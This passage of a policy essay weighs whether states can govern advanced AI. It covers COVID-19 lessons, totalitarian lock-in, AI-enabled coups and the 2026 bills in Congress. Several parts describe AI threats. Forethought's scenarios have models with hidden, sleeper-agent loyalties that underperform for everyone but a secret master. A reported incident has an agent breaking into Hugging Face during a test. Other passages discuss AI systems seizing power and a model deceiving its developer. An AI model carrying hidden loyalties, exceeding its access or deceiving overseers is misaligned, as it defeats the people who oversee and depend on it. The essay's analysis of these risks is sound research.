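Thierer's case is persuasive for mistakes like forty years of high fares, from which a country can recover, and he shows that public ownership would create new opportunities for favouritism. His case is weaker for the dangers that worry Bostrom, because entrepreneurs cannot try again after a failure that leaves too few people alive. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone, which would leave officials less room to reward friends, but he does not explain how these measures would stop a catastrophic model before its release. The Commerce Department soon switched off two models without owning any shares, so rejecting nationalization does not settle how much control the government should have.

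### What COVID-19 implies for AI

Some people who fear AI much more than Thierer does are just as pessimistic about governments. In early 2021 one of them began urging others in online forums on AI risk to treat biological safety as a practice run. This person argued that if governments could not agree to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, even after a pandemic that had cost trillions of dollars and would kill millions of people, they would hardly agree to restrain AI. AI would be harder to restrain because some of the world's richest companies support it, while gain-of-function research had the support of only a small group of scientists and often depended on public money. A year or two later there was still no global ban, and Congress had dropped a proposal for $30 billion in pandemic preparedness. The pessimists concluded that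 any plan that depends on governments acting sensibly is weak.

A related argument is that governments may not learn from small AI accidents, even if AI becomes dangerous gradually enough to give them the chance, as many people hope. Many governments let February 2020 go by without stocking up on protective equipment or tests, although they had the SARS outbreak of 2003 to learn from.

Bate, in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, draws almost the opposite lesson. Writing for the Brownstone Institute, which publishes critics of COVID policy, he argues that governments did too much, imposing extreme measures based on worst-case models, pushing dissenters aside and rarely admitting error. He expects fear of AI to produce permanent emergency rule. Both complaints could be true of a government that reacts late and then overreacts. Both also charge officials with being slow to correct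 themselves, which is the criticism most relevant to AI. Bate adds that liability, competition and reputation restrain private firms better than anything restrains a state. The pandemic cannot establish that, because it didn't show how AI companies behave when strangers bear the risk.

The obvious reply is that COVID-19 is a single case. How much it should change our view depends on how likely a government able to handle AI would have been to mishandle the pandemic. Suppose, for illustration, that you began with a 50 per cent belief that governments could handle AI, and that a government unable to handle AI had a 90 per cent chance of mishandling the pandemic. If a government able to handle AI would have mishandled the pandemic half the time, your belief should fall to 36 per cent. If it would have done so only one time in ten, because the pandemic was so much easier, your belief should fall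 to 10 per cent. If performance on the two tasks is unrelated, your belief should not change.

Optimists argue that a state can be bad at one task and still good at a harder one. Governments prepared for the Y2K computer bug, phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and kept the number of nuclear-armed states small. Pessimists answer that it is easy to ban things nobody much wants. The ozone-damaging chemicals had good substitutes, and chemical weapons were of little use against a major army. Nuclear weapons are a better example for the optimists, since many governments had strong reasons to want them. Stopping their spread was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, so failure at one task doesn't rule out success at a harder one.

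The limited spread of nuclear weapons does not show that governments can manage AI. Bomb-makers need uranium and complex machinery, and the superpowers had both a reason to stop smaller countries from building bombs and the leverage to do it. A bomb also earns its owner no income, while better AI models make money right up to the point where they become dangerous, and nobody knows where that point is. The nuclear record is a good reason not to despair of governments in general, but AI may still be harder to manage than anything they have dealt with before.

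Another reply is that the pandemic did not threaten the state itself. COVID-19 left armies and tax offices intact, whereas an AI system that could disable a power grid would get the attention of every security service. This is a good reason to expect governments to act faster and try harder, and the Commerce Department did issue its June order quickly, but it is little reason to expect good judgement. A frightened government may also decide to build the dangerous system before its rivals do. The superpowers worked hard to keep nuclear weapons from other countries while building thousands of their own.

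The last dispute is over how easily governments could learn. Most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, which was far too slow for a virus but would be quick for a danger that develops over years. Developers can also study the faults of weaker AI systems and hold back a stronger one, whereas no one can study a new virus before it emerges. But more time helps only if the dangers do arrive gradually and someone uses the time. The shortage of masks was also a familiar problem with a familiar solution, while AI will bring problems that no one has seen before. People may also disagree about what a warning means. The unauthorised cyberattacks that AP described in December were a fairly clear warning, and Congress still had no consensus on what to do.

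Comparing past cases by the features that make AI hard to govern, such as large profits, ambiguous warnings and the need for rivals to cooperate, would show how often governments coped when several were present. This would be more useful than a longer list of government blunders, which can't settle the question because optimists can always add another success. If some governments did far better than others in the pandemic with the same information, governments are not bound to fail, though for frontier AI what the United States and China can do matters most.

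The most direct evidence would be a record of official decisions about AI. It would include the models officials held back that turned out to be harmless, the models they cleared that did damage, and the rules they changed after each accident. Outsiders cannot compile this record unless the government publishes its decisions and its reasons for them.

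## The case that state power is the greater danger

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked in *The totalitarian threat* whether a regime like Stalin's could one day rule the whole world and last for a thousand years. His chapter appeared in a book on global catastrophes edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. Caplan thinks that institutions built to prevent a catastrophe could become one, so his chapter is an early objection to the kind of policing and global governance that Bostrom later considered.

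### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

Caplan points out in *What the Future Holds*, extracts from the chapter posted on his blog Bet On It, that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years before its enemies destroyed it. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. If it was luck, future dictators could learn from these failures.

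Only Hitler's regime fell to foreign armies. In the other two, the dictator died and his successors no longer wanted to govern as he had. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a critical summary of Caplan's argument, explains that successors lost faith partly because they could see how much better life was in freer countries. Caplan calls the resulting problem the totalitarian dilemma. A regime that wants to last must keep its future leaders away from foreign ideas, since even an engineer who goes abroad to study tractor design will learn that farmers there own their tractors. But a regime that cuts off this contact falls behind its rivals.

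New technology could solve the problem of succession. Dictators who lived much longer would need successors less often. Better lie detectors would let a regime promote only true believers, and better surveillance would expose doubters early. In a passage he reprints in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom* (Bet On It), Caplan suggests that a regime could also use genetic tests to protect itself, since political views are partly inherited.

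A world government would remove the other two causes, because it would have no foreign enemies to defeat it and no richer neighbours to make its officials doubt the system. It could also shut out new ideas without falling behind anyone. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the greatest political danger.

Three regimes are not much evidence for a general rule. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice, despite having a rich democracy across the border, so a regime can sometimes manage succession without new technology. This supports Caplan's suspicion that the other regimes could have lasted longer.

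In a later post on Bet On It, Caplan repeats his chapter's estimate of a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. That is about half a per cent per century if spread evenly. He admits the figure involves guesswork, and says he has never lost a night's sleep over the danger. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower, because few long-lasting regimes would be perpetual. But Caplan's estimate does not require a perpetual regime, so they may disagree less than it seems.

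### Fear as a route to world government

Caplan worries most that exaggerated fears of doom could lead countries to unite under one government, which then becomes totalitarian. He sees a precedent in fascism and communism, both of which persuaded people that a grave danger demanded great sacrifices. He concludes that "moderation and inaction are underrated", pointing out that many countries that did nothing in particular about poverty grew rich, while some that waged total war on it starved. But we can learn little from this example about handling an engineered virus, because a poor country that waits can still grow later, while a country that waits too long to contain a virus may not get another chance.

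The investor Peter Thiel makes a similar argument in religious language. In a June 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he said that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon. He also proposed adding a totalitarian world state to the usual list of existential risks. The argument does not depend on the theology, because people frightened of bombs, viruses or AI may accept a world authority that promises safety and then find that they cannot get rid of it.

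So far, fear has had more modest results. After 1945 some prominent scientists called for a world government to control atomic weapons, but states built their own arsenals and later signed treaties. The alarm about AI in 2026 has led mostly to voluntary measures. But AI has not destroyed a city, and Bostrom expects that public resistance would collapse only after disasters on that scale. He and Thiel largely agree on what fear could do, but disagree mainly about whether a world authority could be worth the risk.

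### How AI could replace the people a ruler needs

Even if a world government never forms, power could become just as concentrated inside one country. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group, or even one person, could seize power by using AI in place of the people whose cooperation a coup has always needed. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

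Even a dictator depends on soldiers, clerks and workers, who can refuse to obey. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it gave up power. He also describes the political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory of how military coups succeed. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so the plotters try to convince everyone that they have already won. They seize the radio station, announce that the generals support them and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army may be enough if the rest do not know what their comrades think.

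In a mature democracy this is very hard, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be too. Robots that replaced those soldiers would obey whomever their designers had trained them to obey. Forethought identifies three ways this could go wrong.

AI systems could be made openly loyal to one leader. A president is commander-in-chief and could reasonably insist that military robots follow his orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the designers train the robots to obey both the president and the law, but never settle which takes priority. Davidson thinks it might be legal in the United States to program them simply to obey the president. The same could happen in the civil service if a president replaced officials with AI systems that made only minimal legal checks. Inside a company, managers might train AI engineers to follow any lawful instruction because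 stricter rules would slow the work, even though a lawful instruction can still help someone prepare a coup.

Obedient AI would also let a government make fuller use of powers it already has. Most governments lack the staff to enforce every law, so a tax office may audit only a small share of returns. With cheap AI workers, it could audit every return filed by the president's critics and ignore those of his friends. This large increase in state capacity, usually a good thing, would require no new law.

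An AI system could have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. A chief executive could order the company's AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors, including some eventually used by the armed forces. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them, although current versions are crude. Forethought considers company leaders most likely to do this, but the director of a government AI project would have the same opportunity, and a foreign spy might too.

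**Exclusive access.** If everyone had equally good AI, rivals could keep each other in check. But officials have good reasons to keep the best hacking tools from the public, and may then keep them for themselves. The executive order of June 2026 leaves room for this because it sets no date for wider access. A president with the best AI advisers could find gaps in the constitution, outmanoeuvre opponents in elections or fake a foreign cyberattack to justify emergency powers. A company's executives could gain a similar advantage, especially once AI has replaced the employees who now share access to its strongest models.

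Each of these problems makes the others worse. A leader with exclusive access can plant hidden loyalties that nobody else has the skill to find, and systems with a hidden loyalty can underperform for everyone except whoever they are secretly loyal to.

### Why one national project would be riskier than several

Forethought argues that a national project of the kind Aschenbrenner expected would make a coup easier. Outsiders would lack the expertise to check its models for hidden loyalties, and the project could not reliably check itself, because the AI systems it used to do so might be compromised too. With no competitors, it would have less reason to share its best models. The government and the armed forces would depend on a single supplier, so one hidden loyalty or software flaw could affect every system they used.

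The same project might reduce other dangers. It could spend more on safety because it would not be racing domestic competitors, and it could protect its models better from foreign spies. Davidson even thinks that a very carefully designed project could lower the risk of a coup, since so little now restrains either the companies or the president. But he would prefer several regulated projects. His preference conflicts directly with the case for state control, because putting dangerous work in one place makes it easier to seize as well as to guard.

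### How likely is a coup?

Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but believes countermeasures could make it very low. In the interview, Davidson gave his own estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States as about 10 per cent. He gave no date for it and called the number "very made up".

He thinks it fairly likely that only a few companies will develop superintelligence and that their leaders will use it to gain some extra power. He is less sure that anyone would take a drastic step such as planting a hidden loyalty, or that the plan would work. If each step has a 40 per cent chance, the chance of both is 16 per cent, which he considers close enough to 10 per cent. As he talked, he wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because either a company or the executive branch could attempt a coup. If the two routes were independent and each had a 16 per cent chance,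 the combined chance would be 29 per cent. These results depend heavily on the guesses behind them, since a single route would have only a 4 per cent chance if each step had a 20 per cent chance.

Davidson gives roughly the same 10 per cent probability to AI systems taking power for themselves, so his estimate for people seizing power does not show that they are a greater danger than the technology. That estimate also includes coups by company executives. Someone who thinks the state is the *greater* danger needs a further argument, for example that government control would increase the risk of tyranny more than it reduced the risk of an accident. Davidson is more pessimistic about China and Russia, whose leaders already have so much power that they are halfway to a takeover.

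### Losing control without a coup

Hadshar, one of the three authors, also worries about a slower process in which nobody breaks the law. She told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that the United States might keep holding elections that no longer decide much. Parties would use AI systems made by large technology companies to choose candidates, and the systems would favour candidates who approved of those companies. Most voters would have no job and would back whoever promised the best state benefits. A few oligarchs would settle foreign policy and investment.

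People would have lost their bargaining power well before this point. Governments need healthy, educated citizens partly because those citizens work and pay taxes. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar describes a future in which AI companies provide most of the government's revenue. Officials would then have less reason to care what citizens want, like the rulers of some oil-rich countries today. Strikes would also have little effect, because nobody would need the strikers' labour.

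In her main scenario, the US government fears losing to China and places all AI development under a council of officials and executives. The leading company supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger, the council's economic models predict disaster, and he drops the idea. The models are subtly biased in the company's favour, but no one outside the company has the technology to detect this. Although the state has formally gained enormous power, the people who run its software make the decisions.

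Hadshar also considers whether a country or company could outgrow everyone else. No country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income. If one started at a quarter and grew by 20 per cent a year while the rest grew by 3 per cent, it would reach 99 per cent of the world's income in about 37 years. If it grew by 5 per cent a year, it would take almost 300 years. This route therefore matters only if AI makes growth far faster than today and the leader can keep its advantage for decades.

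David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, is even more pessimistic about gradual change. He argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that people could lose control of the future even if every AI system faithfully served its operator. He estimates a 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. That estimate covers more than the rise of a small ruling group, so it is not directly comparable to Davidson's 10 per cent.

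Both a coup and a gradual loss of control could end in *lock-in*, a political order that can no longer be changed from within. AI could remove the weaknesses that Caplan found in earlier regimes. A dictator's AI systems could go on pursuing his aims after his death, and information about life abroad would not make them abandon those aims. A single power that dominated the world would have no rivals. If several powers remained, Hadshar suggests that they might use AI to enforce a permanent agreement dividing the world between them, though nobody knows whether this is technically possible. In a later version of its profile, 80,000 Hours considers such outcomes not particularly likely, because a regime would face serious technical problems and resistance at home and abroad.

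### What might keep power divided

Some people expect AI to make autocrats less secure. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, notes that the internet and encrypted messages have given rebels new tools, but thinks the balance may well shift towards control. Hadshar says AI could help large numbers of people coordinate quickly. This would help them only if they could use good models their government did not control and surveillance did not catch the organisers first.

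Autocrats would also have to trust whoever built their AI. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a president puts a single director in charge of the national AI project. The director plants hidden loyalties in the army's robots, which later surround the White House. A ruler who replaces his generals with software has fewer people to fear, but any one of them could overthrow him. He might also worry that the AI would turn on him by itself. A prudent ruler might therefore keep his human soldiers, which would preserve some of the old restraint on his power. But if he replaced them and then lost power to an engineer, the public would be no freer.

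Rivalry between companies gives better protection. Davidson suggests that a military robot could run on one company's AI while a competitor's system had the power to shut it down, so a plotter would have to corrupt both systems. Hadshar adds that a company might never gain a lasting lead, since AI might not speed up its own development much. But companies in the same country answer to the same government, and a president could send all of them a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

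Foreign rivals are less help to people living under a dictator. A rival country can show them that a better life is possible, but that example took decades to weaken the Soviet Union, and no country is likely to invade a nuclear power to restore its constitution. Competition can also push states to centralize AI development and to deploy autonomous weapons before testing them properly.

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI: exploiting a bad chain of command, planting hidden loyalties, hacking the army's systems, or secretly building a new force. The first three work only after the armed forces have deployed autonomous weapons widely, so slow military automation would leave more time before they become possible. Davidson also doubts that a company could easily plant a hidden loyalty throughout a complicated military system, because the armed forces already look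 for Chinese sabotage and would inspect the designs.

But a coup would not require a fully automated army. Davidson imagines that 10 per cent of the robots are secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent are designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis, in which case the 10 per cent would win. A war could also persuade generals to automate much faster than they had planned.

A president can also dismantle a democracy without using the army. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades before its leaders filled the courts and legislature with supporters and gradually removed the limits on their power. AI could help a president do this sooner by giving him more obedient officials and better political advice than his opponents have. He would still need human police and soldiers to cooperate if he lost an election and refused to leave.

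## The case for a capable state under constraint

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty needs both a state strong enough to enforce laws and a society organised enough to control that state. If they are right, people who fear both a catastrophic technology and a president with an obedient robot army don't have to choose between a strong state and a weak one.

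### The narrow corridor

When the state is too weak, people live with feuds or under the strict customs of their kin, and when it is too strong for society to control, its rulers do as they like. Liberty exists only in the corridor between these conditions, and a country has to keep moving to stay there. Each time the state takes on a new task, citizens need a new way to watch it, and once they can watch it, they can safely ask it to do more. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place.

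Ancient Athens is one of their main cases. Around 594 BC, rich families were holding poorer Athenians in bondage for debt. Solon, whom the city had appointed to settle the conflict, banned loans secured on a person's body and gave ordinary citizens a larger part in politics. Some 85 years later, Cleisthenes built up the state by replacing the old kinship tribes with districts and creating a council of 500 to prepare the assembly's business. The Athenians also gained a way to remove their own leaders. Once a year they could vote to hold an ostracism, in which each citizen scratched a name on a piece of pottery. If at least 6,000 took part, the man with the most votes had to leave for ten years. They ostracized Themistocles, who had saved the city from the Persians. Women and slaves had no vote.

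The economist Samuel Hammond applied the theory to AI in his essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He warned that AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Private individuals may gain abilities that only intelligence agencies once had, while officials still work with old software and slow procurement. If every landlord and tenant had a tireless AI lawyer, for example, a housing court with three judges would soon stop functioning. Or the state may use AI to watch everyone, and society would no longer be able to control it. Hammond concluded that governments need to adopt AI themselves as well as regulate it. Adopting AI would keep the court working, but it would also give officials the easy enforcement that Forethought's researchers fear.

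The main criticism of the theory is that it is hard to test. Nobody has an independent measure of how strong a society is, so people can end up placing a country in the corridor just because it stayed free. Weimar Germany had an able civil service and a dense network of unions, clubs and parties, and it still fell to Hitler. Acemoglu and Robinson explain that the contest between state and society had become a fight in which each side tried to destroy the other. That may be true, but it would have been hard to predict from the theory in 1928. The theory also describes adjustments that took generations, whereas a new AI model can change what a government can do within a month. When one side gains a new power, the theory is therefore more useful for asking what will grow on the other side to match it than for forecasting the outcome.

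### Needing less control in the first place

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather reduce the need for policing. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", in which the d stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic. Governments and donors would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as air filtering and ultraviolet light against airborne disease, software that a computer can prove free of certain flaws, and tools that let readers add corrections to misleading posts. Buterin thinks places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, tend to be freer, because where attack is easier people must either fight constantly or accept a protector who may exploit them.

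Buterin goes beyond Tabarrok's general optimism about antidotes, because he wants someone to choose which technologies to favour. This is attractive as policy, since clean indoor air, for example, would be worth having even if no one ever engineered a virus. But the owner of an office block pays for the filters while everyone the workers meet shares the benefit, so the market will provide too few of them. Somebody has to set building standards or spend public money, so d/acc still needs a capable state, though one with fewer secrets and police.

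Defensive technology fails to help where defence and attack use the same tool. An AI model that finds software flaws protects a bank that fixes them overnight but endangers a hospital that updates its computers once a year. Better vaccines would not restrain a president whose military robots obey only him, and encrypted messages might help his opponents organise but would not stop the robots.

In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin accepted that defence might not be ready in time if very powerful AI arrived within a few years. He preferred to begin with legal liability. If that proved too weak, he suggested building large-scale AI chips that would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them unconnected with any military, renewed permission each week. The permission would cover every chip or none, so no official could use it to switch off one company while sparing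 a favourite, as the Commerce Department could when it wrote to Anthropic in June. But the bodies could not stop one reckless developer without stopping everyone else's large-scale AI too, which would make them reluctant to act.

### Checks on an AI authority

Most designs for restraining an AI authority follow Madison in giving other people both the means and the motive to resist it. They are meant to prevent different abuses.

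If only the president's staff can use the best models, Congress and the courts cannot check what those staff are doing with them. Giving all three branches access at the same time, through accounts that the executive cannot close, would prevent this. Congress did something similar in 1974, when it created the Congressional Budget Office to stop depending on the White House for budget figures. But each extra copy of a powerful model gives spies another place to steal it from, so giving access to a small technical staff in each branch would be safer than giving it to every member's office.

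Independent auditors are meant to stop a developer from judging its own work and the government from being the only judge of it. How well they do this depends largely on who pays them. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the top-rated securities later failed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This would make the developers the auditors' customers.

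The alternative is for the government to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that this could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. But it adds that testing before release is only as effective as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, allows. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and one team needs 30 days to test each model. Three teams could test all 30 models in a year, but one team could test only about 12. The other 18 would have to wait or be released untested, even if the law required tests.

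Publishing the reasons for an order makes it harder for a state to punish a company under the pretext of safety. The June order against Anthropic contained no details that outsiders could check. Publishing some details would help criminals, so an agency could publish its finding and the rule it applied, and show the technical evidence to a court in private.

A court can force a correction, but judges are slow and know little about AI. A dangerous model may spread if the government must win in court before a company has to stop, but an unjustified order may ruin a company that can sue only afterwards. American civil procedure already has a compromise for urgent cases. A judge may issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under a similar rule for AI, the agency could halt a release at once but would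 have to persuade a judge within two weeks to keep the halt in place. The June order lasted 18 days, so the department would have had to defend it in court or drop it four days earlier.

Expiry dates can apply to the law as well as to single orders. If a statute lapses after five years unless Congress, rather than the agency, renews it, an emergency power can't become permanent through neglect. The risk is that a rich industry could end the law just by delaying the vote, which could leave the country unprotected at a bad moment.

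The last design separates testing from military use. Testers who see a new model weeks before anyone else will learn what it can break into, and a cyber command would want that information. If the testers pass it on, the safety agency is supplying weapons, and companies have a reason to hide things from it. A separation would give the testers their own staff and budget and forbid them to hand over models or the attacks they discover. The Atomic Energy Commission shows why Congress might want this. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress gave regulation to a separate body. A complete separation would do harm, though, because the people who know most about biological weapons and foreign hackers work in defence and intelligence. They would need to share information about threats with the testers without getting the models in return.

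### When competence hides failure

All of these checks depend on somebody noticing that something has gone wrong. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, suggests that a more capable administration can make problems harder to notice. It is much easier for an official to approve a polished draft from an AI system than to reconstruct the evidence behind it. The official keeps the right to decide, but whoever controls which documents the system retrieves and how it summarises them has most of the influence. When staff notice mistakes, they correct them inside the office, and the public never hears about them.

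Niu takes the mechanism from Chinese imperial history. After the An Lushan Rebellion of the eighth century, the Tang emperors found the civil service too slow for military orders and sent them through palace eunuchs instead. The eunuchs began as messengers but in time decided which reports reached the emperor first, and so which problems he thought urgent, often without having to falsify anything. A legislature that used an AI system run by the executive could end up in the emperor's position, which is a reason to give the legislature its own system.

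To see whether anything similar happens today, Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 using public records of AI failures. Countries with more state capacity and more digital administration had fewer publicly visible failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Capacity may hide failures, or capable states may really have fewer of them, and public records cannot show which. Niu presents the comparison as a test of plausibility rather than a measure of safety. It is weak evidence that capacity hides risk, but a good reason not to treat a low count of recorded failures as proof of safety. Niu proposes adding "auditable friction", for instance by logging what evidence a system showed an official and what it left out, and by giving staff a formal way to dispute its output.

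### Safeguards inside a single national project

If the government built advanced AI itself, outside rivals could no longer do much to check it, so the project would need checks of its own. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it is a good idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.

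Her central proposal is for Congress to authorise a board of technical experts to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model or letting an existing one act more freely. One team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint, and a different team would manage the risks, so that nobody assesses their own precautions. Both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. An engineer could pursue a safety concern anonymously through a representative, and the process would have to end in a decision.

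Bad news would also have to reach leaders quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, the system that American agencies set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. That speed is encouraging, but a president can still ignore a prompt warning.

These safeguards would work better against accidents than against coups. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a plan for "internal power grabs", but a board can refuse permission only for what it knows about, and it would be checking the people it supervises with AI systems that those people run. The board would be more useful against a coup if Congress chose some of its members and those members could test the project's models on equipment that the project's director did not control.

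### Four bills in Congress

By early December 2026 several members of Congress had proposed bills on parts of this debate. Three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and the revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) a narrower power.

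| Bill | Who tests | Who can block a model | When they can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary | Before internal or public use, or in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Commerce, by refusing approval | Before every release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Commerce | When a model appears dangerous |
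| AI Kill Switch Act | Relies on incident reports | DHS, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | After an incident |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. MONITOR is a licensing system. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards and so leaves companies the most freedom.

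The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill might not have applied to that breach, which began inside a test of an unreleased model, because it counts only incidents outside structured testing, in systems that a company offers to others. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would probably have covered the breach. It lists any "loss of control" of a model as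 a critical incident, and its exemption for tests applies only where a model deceives its developer.

The bills would also take effect at different speeds. DHS would have 90 days to write its rules. As introduced in July, FRONTIER gave the new regulator 180 days for its three main sets of rules, according to the Trahan office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Under SAFE, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the act would begin only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the act's biggest problem. If Barnett's lowest estimate is right, and the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it would fall about fivefold in that time. The delay is also a problem for anyone worried about abuse, because the secretary could stop a model long before the embedded evaluators arrived to say which models are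 dangerous.

The proposals differ most from what the industry wants on court review. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office promises "strong government oversight and due process" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Under general American administrative law, a company can usually challenge an agency's decision in court, but only once it is final. Anthropic's draft bill would put the court first. Only the Commerce Department could act against a dangerous model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that this arguably makes it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. He has a point about speed, but the draft would also have prevented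 the kind of unexplained letter that Anthropic received in June. An order that takes effect immediately but lapses unless a judge approves it would meet both concerns better than either the outline or Anthropic's draft.

Madison would have noticed that, in the July version of FRONTIER, the commerce secretary picks the under secretary who writes the rules, receives the incident reports and licenses the verification organisations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on that version, notes that the secretary could also order a developer to suspend a model, even one used only inside the company. If the secretary held a grudge, no independent official within the department would be there to check them. Putting the regulator in Commerce keeps it outside the military chain of command, but that alone does not stop testers from sharing what they find.

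The three Commerce bills do preserve one of Madison's precautions, since none overrides stronger state laws. If Washington decided to protect a favoured company, California or New York could still enforce its own rules. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have displaced many state laws. In July the lawyer Charlie Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance for that reason (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). Under the current bills, developers would have to follow several sets of rules, and AP reports that lawmakers have not agreed on whether to allow this.

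SAFE also lets victims enforce part of the law by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An official who is friendly with a developer cannot drop such a lawsuit. But no damages award would make up for millions of deaths, and the company might be bankrupt by then.

A strong bill would probably need Republican votes. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry down, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone takes part. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. In early December, Maloy was the only Republican sponsor of any of the three Commerce bills, because Trahan's original Republican partner had not joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

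### Building the institutions before the crisis

If Congress does not act, the rules may be written in response to a disaster. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes a binding international agreement close to impossible for now. A crisis could change that by making the harm from inaction too great to accept. They studied the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and COVID-19, and concluded that a crisis produces better rules when institutions, experts and monitoring equipment already exist. The financial crisis fits this well, since the Basel committee that wrote the new international rules for banks had been meeting since the 1970s.

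Three cases cannot show how often this works, and Wilkinson and colleagues concede that crises have not reliably produced good governance. Their advice is sensible even if governments learn little from crises. They recommend that governments draft treaties in advance, agree on dangers that nobody may create, and keep communicating with rivals. They also recommend giving national AI safety institutes the money and legal authority to respond to an emergency, not just advise.

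They also want emergency powers to have conditions set in advance and to remain democratically accountable. Much would depend on who decides whether the conditions have been met. If a president could make that decision alone, a faked cyberattack would be enough to activate every power in the law. Requiring a second body to confirm the emergency, such as a congressional committee with its own technical staff, might delay the response by a few hours, but a law could let the first shutdown order take effect while the committee reviewed the evidence.

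## COVID-19: warning, testing and restrictions

Nearly every government faced the same virus within a few months of 2020, so the pandemic allows an unusually direct comparison of how states handle a fast-moving danger. Most of them did badly at some point, and the lesson depends on which of four main reasons explains the failure. Officials may have lacked *knowledge*, because nobody could yet tell them what was happening. They may have lacked *capacity*, as when they knew they needed tests but had no laboratory able to make them. *Incentives* may have been bad, because the people who knew the truth expected trouble for telling it. And sometimes officials showed bad *judgement*, choosing wrongly even though they had the facts, the means and little to fear from acting. These problems need different remedies. Funding laboratories can add capacity, for example, but it doesn't protect a doctor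 who will have to answer to the police for reporting the results.

### The warning from Wuhan

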